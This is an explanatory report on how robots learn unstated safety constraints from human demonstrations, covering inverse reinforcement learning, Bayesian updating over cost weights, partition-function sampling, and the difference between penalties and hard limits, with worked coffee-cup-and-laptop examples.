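# How robots infer human safety constraints from demonstrations

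## What a demonstration tells a robot about safety

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task instead of writing out instructions. A person moves the robot's arm by hand or steers it remotely, and the robot records the motion. While demonstrating the task, people also steer around things they do not want touched and keep their distance from other people, but they rarely mention these limits. Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations means recovering the limits from the recording, in a form the robot can still apply after the objects and people have moved.

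Suppose a robot arm holds a cup of coffee at one end of a table, with an open laptop near the middle and a bystander at the table's edge. Someone grips the arm and guides the cup to the far end, swinging wide of the laptop and staying clear of the bystander. Two unstated rules shaped the route: do not touch the laptop, and keep away from the person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with almost this example, and roboticists have used versions of it for years. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), the person pushes the arm aside because they do not want coffee carried over their laptop. The table in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, so the robot has to work out which objects matter.

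### From the table to numbers

A state is a description of the scene at one instant, complete enough to predict what can happen next. In Merker and colleagues' simulation, a state is a list of 109 numbers covering the arm's joint configuration and the positions and orientations of joints and objects. An action is a movement command that takes the robot from one state to the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) models the task as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state. "Markov" means that, given the current state, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

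A trajectory is the sequence of states from the start of a task to its end, together with the actions where they matter. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), people usually record demonstrations by teleoperation or by moving the arm by hand in gravity compensation, a mode in which the motors support the arm's weight but don't otherwise resist being moved.

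The robot has every part of the MDP except the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Much of the robotics literature uses cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped, so the person is trying to keep it low.

The space of possible cost functions is far too large to search, so researchers usually build the cost from a short list of features. A feature, written φ, is a number computed from a state or a trajectory. Each feature has a weight θ, and the cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum

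θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ is a total over all the recorded instants. A larger weight means that the person avoids that feature more.

Contact with the laptop is a yes/no feature, equal to 1 whenever the cup or arm touches the laptop and 0 otherwise. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use only features of this kind, including one for each state and each action, so a forbidden place and a forbidden movement take the same mathematical form.

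The robot needs a graded measure of closeness. For the laptop, Bobu and colleagues use the feature max(0, L − distance), where L is the radius of an imaginary sphere around the laptop. The feature is zero outside the sphere and grows as the cup moves closer within it. Because the values add up over time, a slow pass produces a larger total than a quick one at the same distance. The feature for the bystander has the same form, perhaps with a larger L.

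An invented example shows what the two features can and cannot explain. It sets L to 30 cm and compares the person's route with two others between the same endpoints, each sampled at five instants.

| Route | Length (cm) | Distance to laptop (cm) | Closeness total | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly straight | 90 | 45, 25, 5, 25, 45 | 35 | 0 |
| The person's | 102 | 45, 33, 28, 33, 45 | 2 | 0 |
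| Wider still | 106 | 45, 34, 32, 34, 45 | 0 | 0 |

If length and contact are the only features, no weight on contact can explain why the person took a route 12 centimetres longer than the straight one, because none of the three routes touches the laptop. If we add closeness with a weight of w and give each centimetre of length a penalty of 1, the straight route has a total penalty of 90 + 35w, the person's has 102 + 2w, and the widest has 106. The person's route beats the straight one only if w is above about 0.36 and beats the widest one only if w is below 2, so one demonstration narrows w to that range. This assumes the person picked the route with the lowest penalty of the three. Real people do that only roughly, so a robot works with probabilities over weights instead of sharp bounds.

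With this choice of L, the model cannot represent someone who would like the cup another half metre away, because extra distance adds no value once the cup is outside the sphere. Merker and colleagues instead use horizontal distance to the laptop with no cut-off, so every extra centimetre is worth as much as the last. That seems to overvalue distance when the laptop is at the far end of a long table.

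### Why replaying the motion fails

The simplest way for a robot to use a recorded motion is to replay it. This works until someone moves the laptop onto the path of the detour, and the robot then carries the coffee over it. Abbeel and Ng (2004) made the same point about highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where following an expert's recorded path is useless because the traffic is different each time.

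Behaviour cloning, a less literal form of copying, trains a policy to predict the person's action from the current state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists two weaknesses. A small prediction error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, into states where its next prediction is worse, and the errors compound. The cloned policy also transfers badly to an environment with different dynamics.

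Copying the expert's actions also takes a lot of data. Abbeel and Ng tested a crude copying program on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, in which a few regions carried rewards. The program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert act and moved at random elsewhere. It needed far more demonstrations than their own method, which learned weights on 64 region features and came close to the expert's performance after a few. The test favoured their method, since the features matched the regions that defined the true reward, but it still shows why learning weights takes less data. The 64 weights cover every cell in the grid, including cells the expert never entered.

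A learned cost function still works after changes that break a learned policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped found the field, with observing that a reward function is inherently more transferable than the policy it produces. A tabletop simulation in *Physical Interaction as Communication* supports this on a small scale. In it, a person corrected a robot arm by hand while it carried coffee. One version of the robot bent the rest of its planned path to follow each push but learned nothing about what the person wanted. Another version updated its feature weights. After four corrections it was avoiding a laptop, and it needed fewer corrections overall than the first version.

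Learning safety constraints from demonstrations depends on features that follow the objects. As long as a laptop stays in one place, "avoid this spot on the table" and "avoid the laptop" produce the same demonstrations. The robot in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains with the laptop in one place and then has to carry coffee with the laptop in another. It has not identified which of its trained features belongs to the moved laptop, so its plan ignores the new position and the person has to push the arm away. The robot then shifts both its own path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be, and checks whether a feature it already has would explain the push there.

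### Learning from accidents that never happen

People don't demonstrate unsafe acts such as pouring coffee into a laptop. In a set of careful demonstrations, the feature that records contact with the laptop is zero throughout, so the robot never sees a labeled example of the forbidden act and has to infer the constraint from the act's absence.

The fact that a person never moves the cup through a region is weak evidence that the region is unsafe, because they may have had no reason to go there, just as they had no reason to lift the cup to the ceiling. Avoiding a region is more informative when going through it would have made the task easier. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this idea into a procedure. Suppose the robot knows what the person is trying to minimise, such as path length, and what the arm can physically do. If the person chose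 well, any feasible trajectory that does better on that measure must break a rule the robot has not been told about. For example, the straight route past the laptop is 12 cm shorter and the arm could easily have taken it, so it must break such a rule. The robot generates these shortcuts itself and uses them as the examples of unsafe behaviour that the demonstrations lack.

An earlier driving experiment by Abbeel and Ng used a version of the same reasoning. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles. Their algorithm compares the driver's average feature values with those of other policies and looks for reward weights under which the driver does better than all of them. In the "nice" style, the driver hit no cars, while the policies in the comparison did. That difference was enough to give collisions a negative reward weight of −0.0767.

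Two of the other driving styles show why counting events is not enough. A driver who swerved back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane and a driver who sat in the middle lane ignoring everyone had the same collision value, 0.06. The algorithm gave collisions a reward of 0.1079 for the swerving driver and only 0.0094 for the other, whose strong preference for the middle lane (0.8126) already explained the crashes. This pattern is sensible, although Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees the learned driving performance but not the individual weights.

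The inference fails when the robot misunderstands what else the person wanted. A person might skip the short route because the arm is stiff at that angle, or because a lamp is in their eyes, but a robot that knows only about path length will conclude that they were avoiding the laptop. The inference also fails if the laptop sits in a far corner that no sensible route crosses, because every demonstration then avoids it and the robot can't tell whether that was deliberate. The robot can't ban everything it hasn't seen either, since it would then be stuck with the demonstrated routes. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) focuses on how to balance these risks, since too much caution rules out good trajectories and too little allows high-reward ones that contain unsafe steps.

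### From inverse control to constraint inference

Working back from behaviour to purpose is an older idea than robot learning. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of optimal control. An engineer normally picks a performance index, a formula that scores how well a system behaves, and derives the control law that optimises it. Kalman started from the control law and looked for every performance index that it would optimise. He fully analysed the problem for linear systems with a quadratic loss and a single control variable. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), Boyd and colleagues characterised the general linear quadratic case in 1994.

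Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, moved the question to Markov decision processes and found that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. They called this problem degeneracy, and it remains today. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere and any behaviour is optimal, including spilling coffee into a keyboard. They proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

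Four years later, Abbeel and Ng partly avoided the difficulty. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a policy whose expected feature totals match the expert's will score as well as the expert under the true weights. The robot can then perform well without identifying the right reward. This is useful for repeating the same task in the same setting, but less so for learning what the person considers unsafe, because that requires knowing the weights, which matching the totals does not determine.

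For more than a decade, most work inferred only rewards or costs from demonstrations. Research began to turn to constraints around 2018. Chou and colleagues argued that a car must not collide, whereas a collision penalty can be traded against other costs. They also wanted constraints that carry over from one task to the next. Scobee and Sastry took the reward as given and looked for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) started from their formulation. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) still described the study of constraints as initial work, which assumed that the learner knew the demonstrator's cost function exactly. The table of methods in a 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues has eighteen entries, the earliest from 2019.

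Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) compare two traditions of work on this problem in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Methods descended from Kalman's problem need few demonstrations but typically require an exact model of how the robot moves and a known general shape for the constraint. Methods from reinforcement learning require neither, but they usually need extensive trial and error, during which the robot may break the rule it is trying to learn. Zhang and colleagues fit a model of the robot's motion to the safe demonstrations alone, then use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have scored better. They treat this behaviour as synthetic evidence of what the demonstrator must have been avoiding. In their simulated tests, this recovered constraints more accurately than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and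 no robot had to perform an unsafe motion to supply the data.

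## How the robot updates its beliefs about what a person avoids

People follow the lowest-cost route only roughly. If the robot assumed that they followed it exactly, a wobble of a few centimetres could make it rule out the right weights. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by giving every candidate weight vector a probability and updating those probabilities after each demonstration.

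The cost of a trajectory is C = θ·φ, as before. To connect costs with behaviour the robot needs a model of how people choose, and most researchers use the Boltzmann model:

P(trajectory | θ, β) = exp(−βC) / Z(θ, β).

Z, the normaliser or partition function, is the sum of exp(−βC) over every trajectory the person could have taken. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on differences in cost. With β at 5, a trajectory that costs 0.2 more than another is e (about 2.7) times less likely. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to Luce's axiom of choice, which comes from mathematical psychology and describes decisions among a few distinct options. Trajectories are neither few nor distinct, which causes problems later.

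Bayes' rule turns the choice model around:

P(θ | trajectory) = P(trajectory | θ, β) · P(θ) / P(trajectory).

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to θ before seeing the trajectory. P(trajectory | θ, β) is the likelihood. The denominator is the same for every θ, so the robot can multiply prior by likelihood for each hypothesis and then rescale the results to sum to 1. If the demonstrations are independent given θ, the robot can multiply their likelihoods, or equivalently use the posterior after one demonstration as the prior for the next. The same rule also works for other kinds of teaching. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses one factor for demonstrations, one for pushes that correct the robot's motion, and one for rankings of its trajectories.

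### Three routes past a laptop

Suppose the cup can take three routes. Route A has a length of 1.0 and a closeness to the laptop of 0.8. Route B has a length of 1.3 and a closeness of 0.2, and route C has a length of 1.8 and a closeness of 0. The robot considers three hypotheses about θ: the person cares only about length (1, 0), only about closeness to the laptop (0, 1), or about both equally (0.707, 0.707). It sets β to 5, gives each hypothesis a prior of 1/3, and watches the person take route B.

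Under (1, 0) the costs equal the lengths, so the three exponentials are exp(−5) = 0.0067, exp(−6.5) = 0.0015 and exp(−9) = 0.0001. They sum to 0.0084, and B's share of that is 0.18. The same calculation for the other hypotheses gives the rest of the table.

| Hypothesis θ | Cost of A, B, C | Probability of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00, 1.30, 1.80 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1.27, 1.06, 1.27 | 0.20, 0.59, 0.20 |
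| (0, 1) | 0.80, 0.20, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.27, 0.72 |

The likelihoods of B are therefore 0.18, 0.59 and 0.27. Because the prior is uniform, the robot can compute the posterior by dividing each likelihood by their total, 1.04, which gives 0.17, 0.57 and 0.26. If the person takes B again, the robot multiplies this posterior by the same likelihoods and rescales, which gives 0.07, 0.77 and 0.16.

Route B is the best route only under the middle hypothesis, but the other two keep some probability because the person might have made a mistake. The length-only hypothesis loses more probability because B is 0.3 worse than the best route under it, compared with 0.2 under the laptop-only hypothesis. Had the person taken route A, the posterior would have been 0.79 for length-only, 0.20 for the middle hypothesis and 0.01 for laptop-only. So even after watching the cup pass close to the laptop, the robot would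 still assign about a one-in-five chance that the person cares about the laptop as much as about length.

### The length of θ and the choice of β

All three hypotheses have unit length, meaning that the squares of their weights sum to 1, because θ and β enter the choice model only as a product. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the robot could not distinguish the two settings from any demonstration. The direction of θ gives the trade-off between path length and closeness, while its size describes how strictly the person sticks to that trade-off, which β already describes. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the size of θ so that a β of 5 means the same thing under every hypothesis. The features also need comparable scales. If the robot measured path length in centimetres and changed nothing else, path length would far outweigh closeness under the middle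 hypothesis.

With θ held at unit length, β controls how much the robot learns from one demonstration. The next table shows the same update for a single B with other values of β.

| β | Posterior for (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) | (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At β = 0, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. At β = 20, one demonstration makes the robot nearly certain, which is dangerous if the person is less careful than the robot assumes. After a single inattentive pass along route A, the robot would be 99% sure that the person cares only about length, compared with 79% at β = 5. For safety, it seems better to set β too low than too high, since the main drawback of a low β is that the robot needs a few extra demonstrations.

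Published values of β offer little guidance because each depends on the scale of the rewards in its own problem. Most methods use a fixed value. Bobu and colleagues infer β along with θ to detect missing features, and Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β to allow for uneven attention.

### One estimate or a whole distribution

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) were the first to treat the problem this way, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They addressed the degeneracy that Ng and Russell had found by keeping a probability for every candidate reward instead of picking one.

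They also suggested a uniform prior over a bounded range when nothing is known about the rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior, which peaks at zero, when most states have negligible reward. For the same reason, a Laplace prior on feature weights would suit a cluttered table where the person probably cares about one or two objects. They proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, provided the demonstrator acts optimally and the robot knows the full policy.

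To choose a policy, the robot can use the mean of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is optimal for this mean also minimises the expected loss over the whole posterior. They preferred the mean to the single most probable reward because these posteriors usually have several peaks. In the three-route example, the mean weights after one demonstration of B are about (0.58, 0.66), and B is the best route under them. The theorem covers only average loss, so a robot that must guard against the worst plausible case also needs the rest of the distribution.

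A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the Boltzmann model in a different way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They started from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrator's feature totals. Many probability distributions over trajectories produce the same average totals, and some favour particular trajectories without any basis in the features. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond matching the totals. That distribution is the Boltzmann model over whole trajectories. They then looked for the single θ that makes the demonstrations most probable.

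The search follows a gradient equal to the difference between the feature totals that the model predicts and the totals in the demonstrations. For θ = (0.707, 0.707) and β = 5, the model predicts an average length of 1.34 and an average closeness of 0.28, while the person's route had a length of 1.30 and a closeness of 0.20. Closeness has the larger error, so the search increases the weight on closeness to the laptop relative to length and converges, among vectors of unit length, at about (0.68, 0.73). Without the unit-length rule, the search would never converge, because the probability of B keeps rising towards 1 as both weights grow. This happens because the single demonstration contains no evidence that the person ever errs.

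The estimate (0.68, 0.73) makes B only slightly more probable than (0.707, 0.707) does, and on its own it doesn't show the 17% chance that the person was ignoring the laptop. The posterior in the three-route example combines the two approaches, using Ziebart and colleagues' model of whole trajectories and keeping every hypothesis, as Ramachandran and Amir do. Bobu and colleagues describe their own method as the same combination.

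Ramachandran and Amir's original likelihood instead scores each action separately. Action a in state s is more probable the higher its Q-value, which is the total reward a person can expect from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. As a result, equally good paths can get different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first step. An action-by-action model gives the separate path a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, while the trajectory model gives each a third.

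Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 held-out trips, the trajectory model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the real route in 53% of cases, compared with 50% for the action model. This is a modest gain in predicting routes, which is not quite the same as recovering what drivers want.

### Why the normaliser is hard to compute

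With three routes, Z is a sum of three numbers. Even if a real arm could make only four movements at each of 20 steps, it would have about a trillion trajectories, and each extra step would multiply that by four. Joint angles also vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral that nobody can solve exactly. Z depends on θ, so the robot needs a new value of Z for every hypothesis. The posterior has a second denominator, P(trajectory), which sums over all hypotheses. Bobu and colleagues call the system doubly intractable, and *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, uses the same phrase.

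The robot needs to divide exp(−βC) by the partition function Z before comparing hypotheses. In the example, C for route B is 1.30, 1.06 and 0.20 under the three hypotheses, so without Z the laptop-only hypothesis would win by a huge margin. This is because exp(−βC) is high for most routes under that hypothesis, including route C, which the person ignored. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) explains the partition function as a kind of average reward over all possible trajectories, so a demonstration supports a hypothesis when its reward is above that average.

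An exact answer is possible in small, discrete worlds. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, storing at each state the summed exponentials of all paths onward from there, so that they calculated shared endings only once. Their road map had over 300,000 segments, and they saved further time by considering only a class of reasonably good paths. This method does not work for a seven-joint arm, because dividing each joint's range into 100 positions gives 10¹⁴ configurations, even without including speed.

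### Standing in for every trajectory

The usual solution is to replace the full set of trajectories with a sample. Bobu and colleagues drew random unit-length weight vectors, ran a trajectory optimiser on each and used the resulting 1,500 trajectories to compute Z. Every trajectory in the sample is smooth, physically possible and good under at least one set of preferences. The researchers concede that this method has no theoretical justification but say it works well in practice.

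A bad sample of routes can badly distort the robot's inference. Suppose the sample contains routes A and B but misses C. The posterior after one demonstration of B is then 0.10, 0.40 and 0.51, and the most probable hypothesis is that the person cares only about the laptop. If the sample had included C, the choice of B would have counted against that hypothesis, because someone who cared only about the laptop would probably have taken C.

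Near-duplicate routes also distort the result. If the sample contains three routes almost identical to B, they split the probability between them, so each is assigned less, and the posterior flattens to 0.23, 0.47 and 0.30 even though nothing about the person has changed. *LESS is More* describes this as under-learning from demonstrations in crowded parts of the feature space and over-learning from those in sparse parts.

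The Boltzmann model mispredicts how people choose when some of the options are similar. In a browser study, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues showed one group two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw two extra routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand route. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The proposed fix, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by the number of similar ones around it, and it predicted that 47.5% would go left.

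The team then asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint arm carrying a coffee mug, with instructions to keep it away from a laptop, away from their own body or close to the table. For each demonstration, they recomputed the posterior with ten different trajectory samples and measured how much the results varied. On the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent posteriors than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The study couldn't measure which model was more accurate because the people's true weights were unknown. Still, the laptop results suggest that drawing a second sample and seeing whether the posterior changes is an easy check for anyone using the standard Boltzmann model.

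Importance sampling corrects for the fact that a sampler visits some trajectories more often than others. If q is the probability density with which the sampler draws a trajectory, then with M samples

Z ≈ (1/M) · Σ exp(−βC) / q.

Because of the division by q, a route that the sampler draws ten times too often counts a tenth as much each time. The best sampler would draw trajectories in proportion to exp(−βC), but that requires knowing the cost C, which the robot is still trying to learn. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) got around this by repeatedly updating the cost using the current samples, improving the robot's policy a little under that cost, and collecting new samples from the improved policy. A physical robot used the method to learn to place a dish gently in a rack. Finn and colleagues also showed that leaving out the division by q, as some earlier researchers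 had, fails to recover good costs.

The estimate can still be badly wrong if the sampler misses low-cost trajectories, as with route C. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) notes that the estimate's variance then becomes very high, and describes mixing the demonstrations into the sampling distribution to address this. Demonstrations are likely to have low cost because a person chose them.

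Nine years on, *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the partition function as the main computational challenge and relies on importance sampling. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, reduce the number of samples needed. They generate each sample by solving an optimal control problem, so that none is an aimless motion, and adjust how much each counts towards Z. Like Finn and colleagues, they return a single cost function, though a Bayesian method could estimate Z in the same way for each hypothesis.

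### Searching the space of weights

Once the robot can estimate a likelihood, it has to decide which values of θ to try. A grid is enough for two or three features. Bobu and colleagues used one for three features (efficiency, height above the table and closeness to the laptop), which makes the posterior a short table like those above. But grids grow quickly as features are added, and ten values for each of eight weights make 100 million combinations.

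Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the grid by moving randomly through the space of weights and spending more time where the posterior is high. Suppose the chain is at (0.707, 0.707) after the person has taken B once, and the algorithm proposes a move to (0, 1). It computes likelihood times prior at both points and divides the new value by the old one, which gives 0.27/0.59, or about 0.45. The chain moves if a random number drawn between 0 and 1 is below 0.45. Otherwise it stays and counts the current point again. The reverse move has a ratio above 1, so the algorithm always accepts it. After many steps, the share of steps spent near each θ approximates its posterior probability. With continuous weights, each proposal is usually a small random change to the current point.

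Of the two denominators, only P(trajectory) cancels in the ratio, because it is the same at both points. Z(θ, β) differs between them, so the algorithm still needs a value for it at every step.

In Ramachandran and Amir's version, which scores actions, the sum runs over only the few actions available in each state, but finding the Q-values for a proposed reward requires solving the whole planning problem. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. A small step in reward usually changes that policy only slightly, so a few rounds of correction are enough. They also proved that the chain converges quickly under a uniform prior and suitably small rewards. However, their proof drops the normaliser of the choice model as though it were constant. The normaliser varies with the reward, so it isn't clear how much of the guarantee holds when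 an implementation includes it.

Planning inside every step still takes a lot of computation in recent work. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses the accept/reject rule with β = 5 on a grid of 100 cells. Computing each likelihood requires 100 rounds of planning updates, and a full run on 20 short demonstrations takes 134 seconds.

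Their method also drops the assumption that every demonstration comes from someone with the same θ. This matters if one person stays far from the laptop and another does not, since a single estimate would average them into someone who keeps a middling distance. The sampler groups the demonstrations while it learns weights for each group. It separated two types of simulated demonstrator perfectly but learned little about what either type wanted. After scaling to unit length, the learned weights were on average 1.36 away from the true ones, close to the 1.41 between two unit vectors at right angles.

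### Faster posteriors since 2024

The biggest change to the computation comes from reversing the order of work. Going from a reward to its Q-values requires planning, but going from Q-values to a reward takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The immediate reward is an action's total value minus the discounted value of what follows. ValueWalk, the algorithm in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), therefore runs its Markov chain over Q-values and converts them to rewards. This makes each step simple enough to differentiate, so the sampler can use gradients to move towards more probable regions. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk in discrete environments.

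In small problems, a robot can feasibly update its beliefs repeatedly. In the experiments of *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner reran its MCMC sampler from scratch after each new demonstration. Each run took 100 warm-up steps and then drew 200 samples, of which the learner generally kept 50.

Larger problems need variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The algorithm uses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to fit the posterior as closely as the family allows. The result can look precise but be wrong. The 2025 active-learning experiments included one variational method, whose uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to use.

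*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean and a spread for every Q-value, as well as the correlations between Q-values, and then uses the equation above to derive the distribution over rewards. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every action's Q-value in a state doesn't change which action the person prefers, so the uncertainties in those Q-values are correlated.

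The tests of QVIRL used 100 random grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each, and took ValueWalk's samples as the reference. A 90% credible interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals did so 90% of the time, ValueWalk's 89%, and those from AVRIL, an earlier variational method, only 52%, so a robot relying on AVRIL would have been far too confident in its reward estimates. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before, and played them about as well as a leading method that gives no posterior.

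QVIRL is weaker in the tails of the posterior, where a safety constraint is most likely to matter. Bajgar and colleagues used each method to produce a cautious policy and scored it on the worst tenth of plausible rewards, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal. ValueWalk's policy scored 62 and QVIRL's scored 50. QVIRL also learns its posterior only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend training it on extra, non-expert trajectories that reach places the demonstrator never went.

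Other methods train a network on many inference problems so that it can be reused on new ones. *MAVRL* trains a network to map feedback to an approximate posterior over rewards, so most of the computation happens before the robot meets a new person. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* does something similar for goals, without computing the partition function.

For a tabletop arm with a few named features, the older method of sampling trajectories and using a grid over θ is probably still the sensible choice. QVIRL's likelihood sums over a finite list of actions, which suits the discrete inputs of a game controller better than the continuous motion of seven joints. With the older method, a posterior over three weights is also small enough for a person to inspect.

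## Penalties and hard limits

The calculations so far treat every preference as a weight. A robot that has learned θ = (0.707, 0.707) will pass arbitrarily close to the laptop if doing so shortens its path enough. That suits someone who mildly dislikes having coffee near electronics, but not someone who wants the cup kept away however long the detour. A robot can represent "avoid the laptop" as a penalty, a set of forbidden states, or a bound on an average. These differ in whether a saving elsewhere can justify an exception.

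### Three ways to write "avoid the laptop"

A soft penalty is one term in the weighted cost used so far. With a weight of 1 on length and w on closeness, the robot minimises

length + w · closeness.

A forbidden set, F, contains the states that the robot must never enter. The robot minimises θ·φ as before, but only over trajectories for which

s_t ∉ F at every time t.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, use this form for limits that everyone shares. Drivers may prefer different routes, for example, but the same speed limits and lane boundaries apply to all of them. The choice model gives zero probability to any trajectory that enters F, and the normaliser Z sums over only the remaining trajectories. Suppose a person cares only about length but may not take route A. With β at 5, they take B with probability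 0.92, compared with 0.59 for someone who weighs length and closeness equally. One demonstration of B therefore favours "A is forbidden" over "equal weights" by only about 1.6 to 1.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a second running total and a budget for it. The robot looks for the policy that minimises

E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ g(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

Here c is the ordinary cost of one step, g is the quantity to limit, d is the budget, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over the randomness in the robot's policy and motion. Much of the literature uses "cost" only for g, which this report calls the safety cost.

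The constraint limits only the average closeness, so individual runs can exceed the budget. If the budget is 0.5, always taking B satisfies it, with a length of 1.3. Tossing a fair coin between A and B also satisfies it, because the average closeness is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and the average length is only 1.15. The coin toss is the best policy under this budget, yet the cup passes the laptop at a closeness of 0.8 on half of all runs. According to Liu and colleagues, the constraint becomes hard only when d equals the smallest total that any trajectory can achieve, usually zero, because no run can then fall below the budget to offset one that exceeds it.

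A designer can instead bound the probability of ever entering F. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes this version as very hard to solve directly. One workaround is to bound the expected number of unsafe instants, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, does this over T + 1 instants by assigning a safety cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe instant and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one. The undiscounted total is the number of unsafe instants minus δ, so keeping its expected value at or below zero keeps the probability of any unsafe instant at or below δ.

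A robot can meet a limit on the probability of contact and still exceed the same limit on the average number of unsafe instants per run. If it touches the laptop on 1% of runs, for five instants each time, it meets a 1% limit on the probability of contact. But it averages 0.05 unsafe instants per run, which is five times the limit of 0.01.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

For one fixed task, a limit and a penalty can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the robot must take the shortest route whose closeness is at most 0.2, which is B. Closeness adds up along the route, so this limit caps the total for each run and doesn't set a minimum distance. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the quantity that the robot minimises:

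L = length + λ · (closeness − 0.2).

The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets how much L increases for each unit of closeness above the limit. The term −0.2λ is the same for every route, so minimising L is the same as minimising length plus a penalty with w = λ. Route B minimises L if 1.3 + 0.2λ is below both 1.0 + 0.8λ (route A) and 1.8 (route C), which holds for any λ between 0.5 and 2.5.

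The robot can find such a value by choosing a route, raising λ by the amount the route exceeds the limit, and choosing again. At λ = 0 it chooses A, which exceeds the limit by 0.6, so λ rises to 0.6. The totals for A, B and C are now 1.48, 1.42 and 1.80, so the robot chooses B. Since B meets the limit exactly, λ stays at 0.6.

If a limit applies separately at every instant, each instant has its own multiplier. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the multiplier is zero whenever the trajectory is strictly inside the limit, so the limit pushes the robot off its preferred path only at instants when the trajectory is exactly at the limit.

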